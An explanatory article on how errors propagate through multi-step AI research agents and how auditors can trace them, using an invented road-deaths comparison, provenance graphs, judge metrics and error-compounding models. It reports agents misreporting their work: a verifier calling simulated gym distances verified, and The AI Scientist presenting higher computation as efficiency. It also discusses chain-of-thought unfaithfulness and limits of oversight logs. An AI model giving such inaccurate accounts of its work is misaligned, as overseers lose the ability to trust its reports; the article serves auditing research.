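# Error propagation in multi-step research agents and how to audit it

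## How research agents divide, retrieve and merge, and what can go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question over many steps by planning searches, reading sources and writing up what it finds. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for the reports such systems write, lists ChatGPT Deep Research, Claude Research and Kimi-Researcher among the commercial systems. Some research agents return a single name or number, while others return a long report with citations.

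Each step builds on the output of earlier steps, so a mistake can carry over into later steps, which is called error propagation. For example, an agent that misreads a table early in a run may copy the wrong number into its notes, base a comparison on it and open its report with that comparison. A less obvious danger is that the agent gathers only true findings but combines them into a false conclusion. Auditing a research agent means examining its trace, the ordered record of a run, to establish which statements in the answer are wrong and where each error began.

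### One run, from the plan to the report

In an invented example, a user asks which of two countries cut road deaths per head faster from 2015 to 2024. Country A has 20 million people and Country B has 10 million, and neither population changes over the period.

The agent first plans its research by splitting the question into sub-questions that it can look up: how many people died on A's roads in 2015, how many in 2024, the same two figures for B, and the population of each country. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this stage query planning and lists three stages after it: acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer.

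The agent sends a query to a search engine, looks at the titles and snippets, and opens a page. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, the search tool returns up to ten results, and the tool for opening pages condenses the content around a goal that the agent specifies. If the goal is "road deaths in Country B in 2024", the tool may drop a footnote about how B counts road deaths before the agent sees the page. The test also limits each run to 250 steps and 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), after which the agent must answer with the information it has.

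Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent also keeps notes, which it updates and prunes as it goes. In many systems the notes pass from one agent to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open-source systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit) and found the same basic roles in each. A searcher condenses the pages the search engine returns, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because the hand-offs often shorten the material and can corrupt the content and the citations.

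Anthropic's Claude Research is structured similarly. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a lead agent devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel, while a separate sub-agent handles citations. Anthropic's own post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes search as essentially compression, with each sub-agent exploring one aspect of the question and passing on only the most important part. This is a good reason to use several agents, but it also means that the lead agent draws its conclusions without having seen most of what the sub-agents read.

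Research agents merge findings into conclusions in the synthesis stage, which happens at different points in different systems. In MS-Agent, a reporter writes one chapter at a time, and then the orchestrator edits the whole report. *CompareDR* describes LongCat-DeepResearch, which researches each section independently and then edits the sections together. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that TTD-DR starts from a rough draft and keeps revising it as new material comes in. An auditor therefore can't assume that a system merges its findings only once, at the end of the run.

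### Short answers and long reports

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, separate "deep search" agents, which look for a specific fact, from "deep research" agents, which write an analytical report. In their formal description, both have the same three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. Deep search agents fail mostly by searching poorly. They stop too soon, trust a snippet without opening the page, or keep issuing vague queries. When Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 100 tasks from the benchmark XBench-DS, premature stopping was the diagnosis in 75 of them. Deep research agents tend to fail later, after they have gathered plenty of material. They overlook a conflict between sources, invent content to fill a gap, or drift away from the question.

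Short answers are much easier to check. BrowseComp, a common test for search agents, asks questions whose single answer is hard to find but easy to verify, and *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that this way of checking does not transfer to long reports with many claims. The road-deaths question falls in between, because its answer is one letter but the agent has to construct it from several sources. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) sorts tasks by the work they demand, and in the most demanding ones the agent must turn retrieved numbers into a final figure through arithmetic and modelling assumptions. By that standard the road-deaths question calls for deep research, and one of the assumptions is that all the death counts measure the same thing.

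### Serial hops and parallel sub-questions

To find B's figure for 2024, an agent may first have to learn which ministry publishes it and then search that ministry's site. A hop is a retrieve-and-read step whose result a later step needs, so hops run in series. If the agent picks the wrong ministry at the first hop, the mistake affects every later step. Shi and colleagues say sequential planning lets the agent adjust to what it finds, but warn that additional turns can accumulate noise and propagate errors.

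Parallel sub-questions avoid the chain. One sub-agent can look up A's deaths while another looks up B's, and a mistake about A does not affect the work on B. Shi and colleagues criticise this design because the agent plans everything before it has any evidence and often ignores dependencies between sub-questions. The road-deaths question has a hidden dependency of this kind. Whether B's 2024 figure is usable depends on the counting rule behind the other three figures, and the sub-agent looking it up may not have that rule. Some systems use tree-shaped plans, which run independent branches in parallel and keep the order where one sub-question needs the answer to another. This helps only if the planner recognises the dependency.

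### True figures and a false conclusion

Suppose that every search in the invented example succeeds. The agent finds an official source for each figure and copies each one correctly.

| | Deaths in 2015 | Deaths in 2024, as published | Apparent fall | Deaths in 2024, 30-day basis | Fall on a common basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2,000 | 1,500 | 25% | 1,500 | 25% |
| Country B | 1,000 | 700 | 30% | 910 | 9% |

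The populations stay constant, so deaths per head fall by the same percentages as deaths. A's rate falls from 10 to 7.5 per 100,000 people, and B's apparently falls from 10 to 7. The agent reports that B made faster progress and correctly cites a source for each of the four published counts.

But B's source for 2024 counts only people who die within 24 hours of the crash, while the other three figures count deaths within 30 days. Multiplying by 1.3, a conventional correction, raises B's 2024 figure from 700 to 910 and reduces its fall from 30% to 9%. Country A therefore cut road deaths faster, by a wide margin. Any correction above about 1.07 would still put A ahead, because B's fall matches A's 25% at 750 deaths.

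Real statistics have the same problem. UNDRR's *Road Traffic Accident*, a page from the UN's disaster-risk office, counts a person as killed if they die within 30 days, and mentions conversion coefficients for countries that use another threshold. Miranda, López-Rivera and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemiology of Road Traffic Incidents in Peru 1973–2008*, report that the World Health Organization suggests a factor of 1.30 for registries that record only deaths at the scene or on the first day, as the Peruvian police did. Papadimitriou, Iaych and Adamantiadis (2019), in *Understanding and bridging the differences…*, a booklet on why countries' road-death counts differ from the World Health Organization's estimates, note that Egypt's reported total covered only people killed at the scene, while Lebanon's had no time limit. An agent that compared those two totals directly would make the same mistake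 as the agent in the example.

### Inherited errors, local errors and bad merges

If the searcher instead misreads B's 700 as 600, the researcher's note repeats the 600, and the orchestrator correctly calculates a fall of 40% from it. The searcher has made a local error, because its input was right and its output was wrong. The researcher and the orchestrator have inherited that error, though each processed its input correctly.

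Hirsch and colleagues build their method on this distinction. They check each agent's output only against its own inputs, which they assume to be sound, and attribute an error to the agent whose output departs from those inputs. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, which writes the final text, and 14.8% to the researcher, which passes its findings up to the orchestrator.

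Comparing 24-hour deaths with 30-day deaths is a different kind of failure. The retrieved counts are all correct, but the orchestrator wrongly treats them as comparable. This is a synthesis-stage distortion, an error that merging introduces.

Sometimes this is just a local error by the orchestrator. If the researcher's note includes the words "within 24 hours", the orchestrator had the information it needed and ignored it, and checking its output against its input should expose the mistake. But if the note gives only the number, the orchestrator's conclusion follows from everything it received and passes the check. The researcher may pass too, because B's source does give 700. The report can therefore be false even when each agent's output is consistent with its inputs, and the auditor will miss the error unless they can trace each claim back to the definition in the source. The 84.7% figure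 is little evidence of how common such cases are, since Hirsch and colleagues trace only sentences that fail a citation check.

### Harmful errors and ordinary exploration

Traces contain many dead ends, and an auditor would learn little by counting each one as an error. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs and divided each into spans, stretches of the trace that serve one local purpose, such as retrieving a figure or verifying a candidate answer. They labelled a span as an error only if it contributed to a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement that affected how the agent reached its answer. Failed searches, tentative hypotheses, tool noise and mistakes that the agent recovered from did not count as errors by themselves.

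Suppose the agent sees a figure of 650 for B in a news snippet, searches on that basis, and then replaces it with the ministry's 700. The agent has made no error. But if it writes 650 into its notes as settled, that is an error, and so is every later span that relies on the 650.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) turns nearly the same rule into instructions for a language model that looks for errors in traces. The model should mark only committed harmful mistakes. If the harmful commitment appears only in the final report, it should mark the final span alone, and if there is no harmful commitment, it should return an empty list. The last instruction matters because a model told to find errors may well report some even when there are none.

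The number of faulty steps a research agent takes is a poor guide to the quality of its answer. Yu and colleagues ran the model MiroThinker-30B on several benchmarks and counted the steps with a malformed tool call, an ill-chosen tool, a blocked page or a similar fault. On BrowseComp, 75% of its steps were free of such faults, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly. On text-only questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, only 28% of its steps were free of them, but it answered 63% correctly. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these results are not evidence that faults are harmless. Yu and colleagues also observe that agents often recover by trying something else.

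Harmful spans correlate more closely with failure. Wang and colleagues found at least one in most of the failed runs, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. An agent can commit to an unsupported claim and still reach the right answer by luck, so a correct answer does not show that the process behind it was sound.

### The basic measures

Auditing relies mainly on the entailment test, which checks whether a given text is enough by itself to establish a claim. The ministry's table entails "Country B recorded 700 road deaths in 2024" but not "Country B's drivers became more careful", even if the second claim is plausible. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, usually runs the test by taking the text and the claim and returning a verdict. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge.

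Judges make mistakes too, so auditors compare their verdicts with those of people. In a hypothetical run of 12 spans, about the average length in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, human experts mark 4 spans as errors. The judge flags 5 spans, including 3 that the experts marked.

- Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right: 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of the real errors that the judge finds: 3 out of 4, or 75%.
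- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. A judge that flagged all 12 spans would have perfect recall and an F1 of only 0.50.

Unlike recall in retrieval, citation recall measures the report. It is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. In the road-deaths example, the four published death counts have a citation recall of 100%.

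Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller marked errors at random but at their own usual rate. In the run of 12 spans, the judge and the experts agree on 9, so p_o is 0.75. With p_e at about 0.53, kappa is 0.47. A judge that never flags anything would agree with the experts on 8 of the 12 spans, but its kappa would be zero.

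Hirsch and colleagues had two people annotate 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers' automated method reached a kappa of 0.62 against the settled labels and matched them exactly on 76% of the sentences. Since the annotators also disagreed with each other, part of the gap between the method and the human labels may reflect sentences on which careful readers differ.

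## Recording a run so that it can be audited

To explain how the road-deaths report went wrong, an auditor has to find out whether the agent ever saw the 24-hour definition in B's 2024 source and, if so, at which step the agent dropped it. The auditor can learn this from a good trace but not from the finished report.

| What to store | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The plan and every revision of it | Whether the agent ever meant to look up how each country counts road deaths |
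| Each query and its results | Whether a 30-day figure for B was in the results and the agent left it unopened |
| Each page as downloaded, and the text that reached the agent | Whether the page tool cut the footnote |
| Every note, with its source | Whether the researcher wrote "700 within 24 hours" or only "700" |
| Every message between agents | Whether the definition reached the orchestrator |
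| Every draft, including deletions | Whether an early draft had a warning that a later edit removed |

Storing both the original page and the condensed text lets an auditor see what the tool removed. With only the condensed text, an auditor can't tell whether the tool removed a footnote or the page never had one.

The record should include drafts because an edit can change a claim after someone has checked it. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a person approves a claim and an edit then changes its meaning. The evidence and the approval still refer to the old version, while the published page omits a limitation. The claim therefore looks better supported than it is, even though every item in the file is authentic.

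*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems for scientific discovery, adds model and tool versions, prompts, rejected explanations, and failed tool calls. Failures limit how strongly anyone can read a claim. For example, only a record of failed searches shows whether the agent searched three times for a 30-day figure and found none, or never looked.

### Why pages have to be saved

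An auditor who saves storage by keeping only the addresses may later find that a page is behind a paywall or has changed. If B's ministry adopts the 30-day rule next year and revises 700 to 910, an agent that correctly copied 700 will seem to have misread the page.

Cited web pages often change or disappear. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) reports that Massicotte and Botter (2017) found that 23% of the references they checked in doctoral theses no longer worked, and put the share with changed content at about 50%. Public archives preserve only some of the lost pages. Dimitrova and Bugeja (2007) could recover only about 53% of lost citations from the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, though the archive has improved since.

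Language models also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classifies an address as hallucinated if it fails to load and the Wayback Machine has never held a copy. This rule is sensible for someone who has only the report, but it can label a real source as hallucinated, because a paywalled page may return an error to an automated checker and the archive may never have copied it. If the trace includes a saved copy of the page, an auditor can confirm that the source was real.

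The log also needs protection against later changes, since the company that runs the agent usually holds it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents. It found no mention of signed or tamper-evident records in the descriptions of tracing systems it reviewed, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever supplies the log.

### From a log to a provenance graph

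A log lists events in order, but an auditor also needs to know which events a conclusion depends on. A provenance graph records those links. W3C PROV, a general standard for such graphs, has three basic types: entities (data, such as a page or a note), activities (such as a search) and agents (the people or programs responsible).

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It links each use of a tool to the language-model calls behind it, and each call to its prompt, response and model settings. To record this, a programmer adds a marker to each tool's code and runs the language model through a wrapper that stores its inputs and outputs.

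The team demonstrated the system on a workflow that mimics one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a metal 3D printer. An agent using GPT-4o chooses the control settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect the whole object. A user can trace a faulty decision back through the model's response and the simulation scores to the sensor data, or forward to everything it affected. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It illustrates five kinds of query, on a task quite unlike writing a research report.

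In the road-deaths run, a graph of this kind would lead from the conclusion back to B's 2024 page, and every link would look normal because the page did feed into the conclusion. That doesn't mean the page justified the conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates these two relations because a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it.

Some systems therefore build graphs of claims. *VeriGraph* (2026), which covers agents that analyse data, uses separate types of link for computing one figure from another, grounding a claim in data, and deriving a claim from other claims. *Argus* (2026) describes a research agent that maintains an evidence graph as it works and labels each link as support or contradiction. The agent merges findings from the same address so that one page isn't counted as several independent sources.

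A graph for the road-deaths conclusion could look like this:

```
Country B cut road deaths per head faster than Country A
|
+-- A's deaths fell by 25%
|     for:      A's 2015 page (2,000 deaths)
|     for:      A's 2024 page (1,500 deaths)
|
+-- B's deaths fell by 30%
|     for:      B's 2015 page (1,000 deaths)
|     for:      B's 2024 page (700 deaths)
|
+-- Neither population changed
|     for:      the population statistics of A and B
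|
+-- All four counts use the same definition
      for:      nothing
      against:  footnote on B's 2024 page (24 hours)
      against:  definitions on the other pages (30 days)
```

The agent never wrote down the claim in the last branch but compared the percentages as if it were true. Without that branch, all the links in the graph are sound and the conclusion appears well supported. A provenance graph therefore exposes this synthesis-stage distortion only if whoever builds it states the assumptions behind the merging.

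An auditor can also trust some links more than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the software records as events happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. The log can establish that the orchestrator received a note, but a person or model always has to judge whether a page supports a claim, and a citation in the report is only the agent's own declaration. More detailed logging doesn't change this, so the survey recommends logging at the step level and spending the rest of the budget on a procedure for human labelling and a way to replay parts of a run.

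*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside an agent, copies the session unchanged, and has a second model build a graph that groups the records and links claims to evidence. The second model may group or link records wrongly, so the reviewer can always open the originals. In one of two case studies, a coding agent's final status mentioned a single passing test run, while the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. The case studies show how a reviewer could use the graph, but they don't measure whether reviewers find more errors with it.

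### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, a provenance graph and the cited sources. An agent fails this standard if they have to rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs.

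Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers. An outside evaluation found that it had claimed to make training a neural network more efficient when both accuracy and the amount of computation had increased. The logs recorded what the system had run but not why it had presented higher accuracy as efficiency, which took the evaluators hours to work out. The system had drawn a false conclusion from correctly recorded measurements, much like the one about road deaths.

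The Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard has four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back through the agent's reasoning to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim. Each pair of claim and source gets an entailment score from 0 to 1, and the pair counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold, which may vary by field.
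- Contradiction transparency is the number of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by the number that exist.
- Audit effort is the average time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim. The number of steps and sources on a claim's path can serve as a rough automatic substitute.

These measures don't reveal the problem in the faulty road-deaths report. Suppose the report consists of the four published counts, each with a citation, and the conclusion, which has none. All five claims can be traced to sources, so coverage is 100%. All four citations support their counts, so soundness is also 100%. There are no contradictions to count for contradiction transparency, because the pages use different definitions without contradicting each other. Audit effort is the time a human expert takes to audit the report. The expert may well spot the footnote, but one who overlooks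 it will probably finish sooner.

If the conclusion cites all four pages, soundness falls to 50%, because no single page establishes the comparison. Soundness would fall just as far if the comparison were correct, because the formula tests one source at a time. It is therefore a poor test of any claim that needs several sources together.

The AAR standard has had very little testing. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate its formulas with one worked example, in which four sources lead to three claims about whether retrieving documents makes a language model's answers more accurate. An opaque system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, and a transparent one scores 1.0 on all three. The paper explains the 0.25 inconsistently, once as one valid citation out of four and once as one traceable claim out of four, though there are only three claims. It reports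 no trial with expert reviewers, so nobody yet knows how much audit effort such graphs save.

### Cutting the record into spans

Raw logs are too long and messy to label line by line, so Wang and colleagues divided the logs of two agent frameworks into comparable spans before marking errors for TELBench. They first joined each tool call to its result and put the actions of sub-agents back into chronological order. They then started a new span wherever the agent changed its search target, its set of candidate answers, the period it was examining, its standard for verification or the aim of its reasoning. Retries and reworded queries stayed in the same span. People inspected abnormal cases and a sample of the rest, with help from a language model, and made the final decisions on span boundaries.

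Span boundaries affect any statistic that counts spans. Suppose an agent makes 40 searches and then one bad comparison. If each action is a span, 1 in 41 spans contains an error, or about 2%. If the searches form seven spans, the share is 1 in 8, or about 13%, for the same run. Wang and colleagues found errors in 2.9% of retrieval spans, 60.5% of decision-making spans and 51.8% of the spans that produced the final answer. These exact rates hold only for the way the study divided its runs, but a gap this large probably doesn't come from the boundaries alone, and it suggests that committing to a conclusion is riskier than searching.

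Span size also affects how precisely an auditor can locate a bad merge. If one span covers both comparing the countries and writing the conclusion, an error label on it doesn't show whether the comparison or the wording was at fault. But if spans are very short, the comparison and the note that lacked the definition may be dozens of spans apart, and automated error-finders do worse as the number of spans grows. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by grouping records into small units of work and those units into larger phases, but they haven't yet tested whether the same session produces the same groups each time.

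### What the record leaves out

Companies that make commercial agents usually show users only part of the process. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had to reconstruct traces of several such agents from the web pages that users see, and it treats these traces as proxies for the real process. An auditor with only these traces can't tell whether the agent skipped a step or the company didn't display it.

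Even in a complete log, the model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, may not reflect what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options cut accuracy by up to 36%, yet the models' explanations never mentioned the order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a shortcut, in which something in the prompt, such as a misleading hint, changes the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

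How often this happens depends on the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 leading models depended on individual written steps. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 74–88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison, based on only one kind of hint, that also favoured reasoning models.

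Du, Hoyle and colleagues (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026) asked whether a reader can at least pick out the steps that mattered. They cut off small Qwen models' solutions to maths problems after every step and had the model finish each one 50 times from that point. They counted a step as mattering if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, the model twice wondered, in nearly the same words, whether it had made an error. The first time made no difference, but the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

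LLM judges that read the text were poor at finding the steps that shifted the odds of the outcome. The best judge reached about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained specifically for the task reached roughly half of the achievable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on solutions with right ones. These results show that an auditor can't reliably tell from the wording which step decided the outcome. They don't show that most of the reasoning was unnecessary, because a step that didn't shift the odds may still have been logically necessary.

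These experiments used maths problems and other short tasks. Research agents differ in that much of their work leaves external evidence. A query or a downloaded page is evidence of what the agent did, whatever the model wrote about it. Merging leaves much less evidence, because it happens largely inside the orchestrator's model calls. The log holds the notes that went in, the text that came out and perhaps the model's own account of how it produced that text from the notes. To find out whether the missing definition caused the false conclusion about road deaths, an auditor would do better to add "within 24 hours" to the researcher's note and rerun the orchestrator several times than to rely on the model's account. The rerun is possible only if the trace holds the orchestrator's original input in full.

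## Estimating how errors build up over many steps

A trace covers only one run, so an auditor also needs to estimate how often runs go wrong and how far a mistake spreads. These estimates help the auditor decide how many runs to examine and which steps to check first. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right, but it relies on assumptions that research agents rarely meet. Experiments give some idea of which assumptions matter most.

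### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a run has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is p^N. At p = 0.99, that chance is 50.5% after 68 steps and just under 50% after 69, so an agent that errs on average once in a hundred steps is slightly more likely than not to have made a mistake by step 69.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent can finish with a given chance of success s. The length is H = ln(s) / ln(p). For an even chance it gives:

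| Accuracy per step | Step at which success falls below one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. The same improvement would look negligible on a benchmark of short tasks.

Sinha and colleagues state two assumptions behind the formula p^N: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Applying it to a research agent also assumes that every step is necessary, which is plainly false. Only 28% of MiroThinker-30B's steps on GAIA were free of faults, so p^N would predict a success rate below 8% after two steps, far less than the 63% that Yu and colleagues measured.

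### Adding repairs and merging

The estimate can easily include repairs if the agent makes them immediately, before a later step uses the wrong result. Let e be the error rate per step and c the share of errors that the agent repairs. The chance that a run of N steps has no unrepaired errors is then (1 − e(1 − c))^N. With a 5% error rate over 20 steps, this chance is 36% without repairs. If the agent repairs 60% of its errors, only 2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to 67%.

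The same arithmetic applies to parallel work. If a comparison needs findings from five workers, each 90% reliable, all five are right 59% of the time. If an orchestrator checks the findings and corrects half of the errors, each finding is 95% reliable and all five are right 77% of the time. If the five workers instead all answer the same question and the orchestrator takes a majority vote, the answer is right 99% of the time, provided the workers make their mistakes independently.

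These figures leave out errors made when the orchestrator merges the workers' findings. If merging distorts one report in ten, the 77% falls to 70%, and it could not exceed 90% even if the workers made no errors. In the road-deaths example, every retrieved count is correct, so the workers' part of the formula equals 1 and the failure comes entirely from the merging. An auditor who checked only the retrieval steps would find no errors in that run.

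### When the steps are not independent

A 5% error rate over 20 steps can produce almost any success rate, depending on where the errors fall:

- If errors strike at random, 36% of runs are free of them.
- If the agent never errs on half of the questions and errs on 10% of steps in the other half, 56% of runs are free of errors.
- If it always gets the same 19 steps right and always fails the remaining one, no run succeeds.

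Differences between questions raise the success rate above p^N, while differences between the steps of a question lower it. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how whole runs turn out.

None of these cases allow one error to cause another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) account for that possibility in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a three-state model. A run is clean until an error enters, then contaminated until the agent either removes the error or fails beyond recovery. The road-deaths run becomes contaminated when the agent misreads B's 700 deaths as 600, and becomes clean again when the agent reopens the ministry's page and corrects the note.

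```
            3% per step                5% per step
   clean  --------------> contaminated ------------> failed
          <--------------
          recovery: 0% or 25% per step
```

With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid outright failure over 100 steps, and only about 5% end clean. With a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step, both figures rise to about 60%. Wang, Wen and colleagues chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. For a research agent, the share of runs that end clean matters more, because a run that ends contaminated still delivers a report containing the error.

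Some data suggest that errors make further errors more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a coding agent, SWE-agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. However, difficult tasks would produce the same pattern even if the first failure had no effect on later edits. To test whether one error causes others, researchers have to insert the first error deliberately.

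### Where errors enter in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Nearly all the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the step where it surfaced, and any evidence against it along the way.

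The faults entered early, typically 18% of the way through the run. This is partly because the method looks for the earliest fault, but in 37 of the 88 Who&When runs the fault also came before the step that people had marked as decisive. Usually a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it. The fault was a bad decision despite adequate information in 42% of the runs, a fabricated fact, lookup or check in 26%, and an observation that the agent misread or dropped in 11%. Misread or dropped observations took longest to surface, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications.

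In 68 of the failed runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. For example, the orchestrator might receive the words "within 24 hours" and ignore them. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

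An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the run was looping and planned a different next action, but kept the assumption that had caused the loop.

Claude then judged which controls could have observed and reached each fault. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use would have reached 74% of the faults, and a fixed statement of the task and its success criteria 67%. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world would have reached 43%, and recording a source for every stored fact 38%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or instruction that the agent would have followed again.

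Nobody has rerun the agents with these controls in place, so the percentages estimate the share of failures each control could apply to and are weak evidence of how many it would prevent. The study also cannot provide a recovery rate for the three-state model, because it covers only failed runs. It leaves out runs in which the agent recovered from an error, as well as successful runs that contained harmful errors. No person has checked a sample of Claude's records, although the step Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

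A text search of the whole collection, which required no judgement from Claude, found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 runs by Microsoft's Magentic-One system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

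### What earlier mistakes do to later steps

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up in a controlled experiment. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

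Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, whereas p^N assumes it stays constant. Inherited errors can't explain the fall, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. To find the cause, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it.

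Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect and could do far more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Research agents now generally use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less than it affected the models in this experiment. Reasoning helps less with inherited errors. In the running-total task, the model can still see the dictionary and all the earlier words, so a reasoning model can in principle recalculate the total. An orchestrator that receives a note with the figure "600 deaths" can't check it without going back to the page. If the figure is wrong, reasoning may keep it from making unrelated errors more likely, but won't correct it.

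### When splitting the work helps

If a history of mistakes makes a model's later steps worse, one remedy is to hide that history. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the winning strategy given to the models in advance. In the most extreme version, a fresh model call made each move and saw only the current position. This generally worked better than solving the puzzle in one go or restarting periodically, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the harder versions.

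The drawback of complete isolation is that no later call can detect an earlier wrong move. This hardly mattered in Tower of Hanoi, because OpenAI's o4-mini erred on at most 8% of attempts at any move, and voting among several attempts removed most of the errors. In Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same mistake. Voting makes the final answer on such a move more likely to be wrong. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all agree, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

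Pushkin and Abbé's method, also called LEAD, restores a little context where the model seems unsure. It samples the next move several times and accepts it if every sample agrees. Otherwise the model plays out eight moves ahead from the current and the previous position, discards any sequence that conflicts with moves already made, and votes on what remains until one move leads by three. The results for o4-mini on Checkers Jumping were:

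| Pieces on each side | Moves needed | Isolated moves | Isolated moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

LEAD also solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. The difficult moves differed between models, so combining models might help too.

The trade-off between isolation and context also applies to parallel sub-questions, such as those in the road-deaths run, although research questions, unlike puzzles, don't have a known correct move at every step. LEAD would probably not fix that run, because it looks further only when samples disagree. If the note gives "700" without the definition, the orchestrator may well conclude in every sample that B did better.

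### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. In one team design, agents worked independently and the system only joined their outputs. In another, a central orchestrator directed and checked the agents. According to the introduction, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central coordination limits this to a factor of 4.4.

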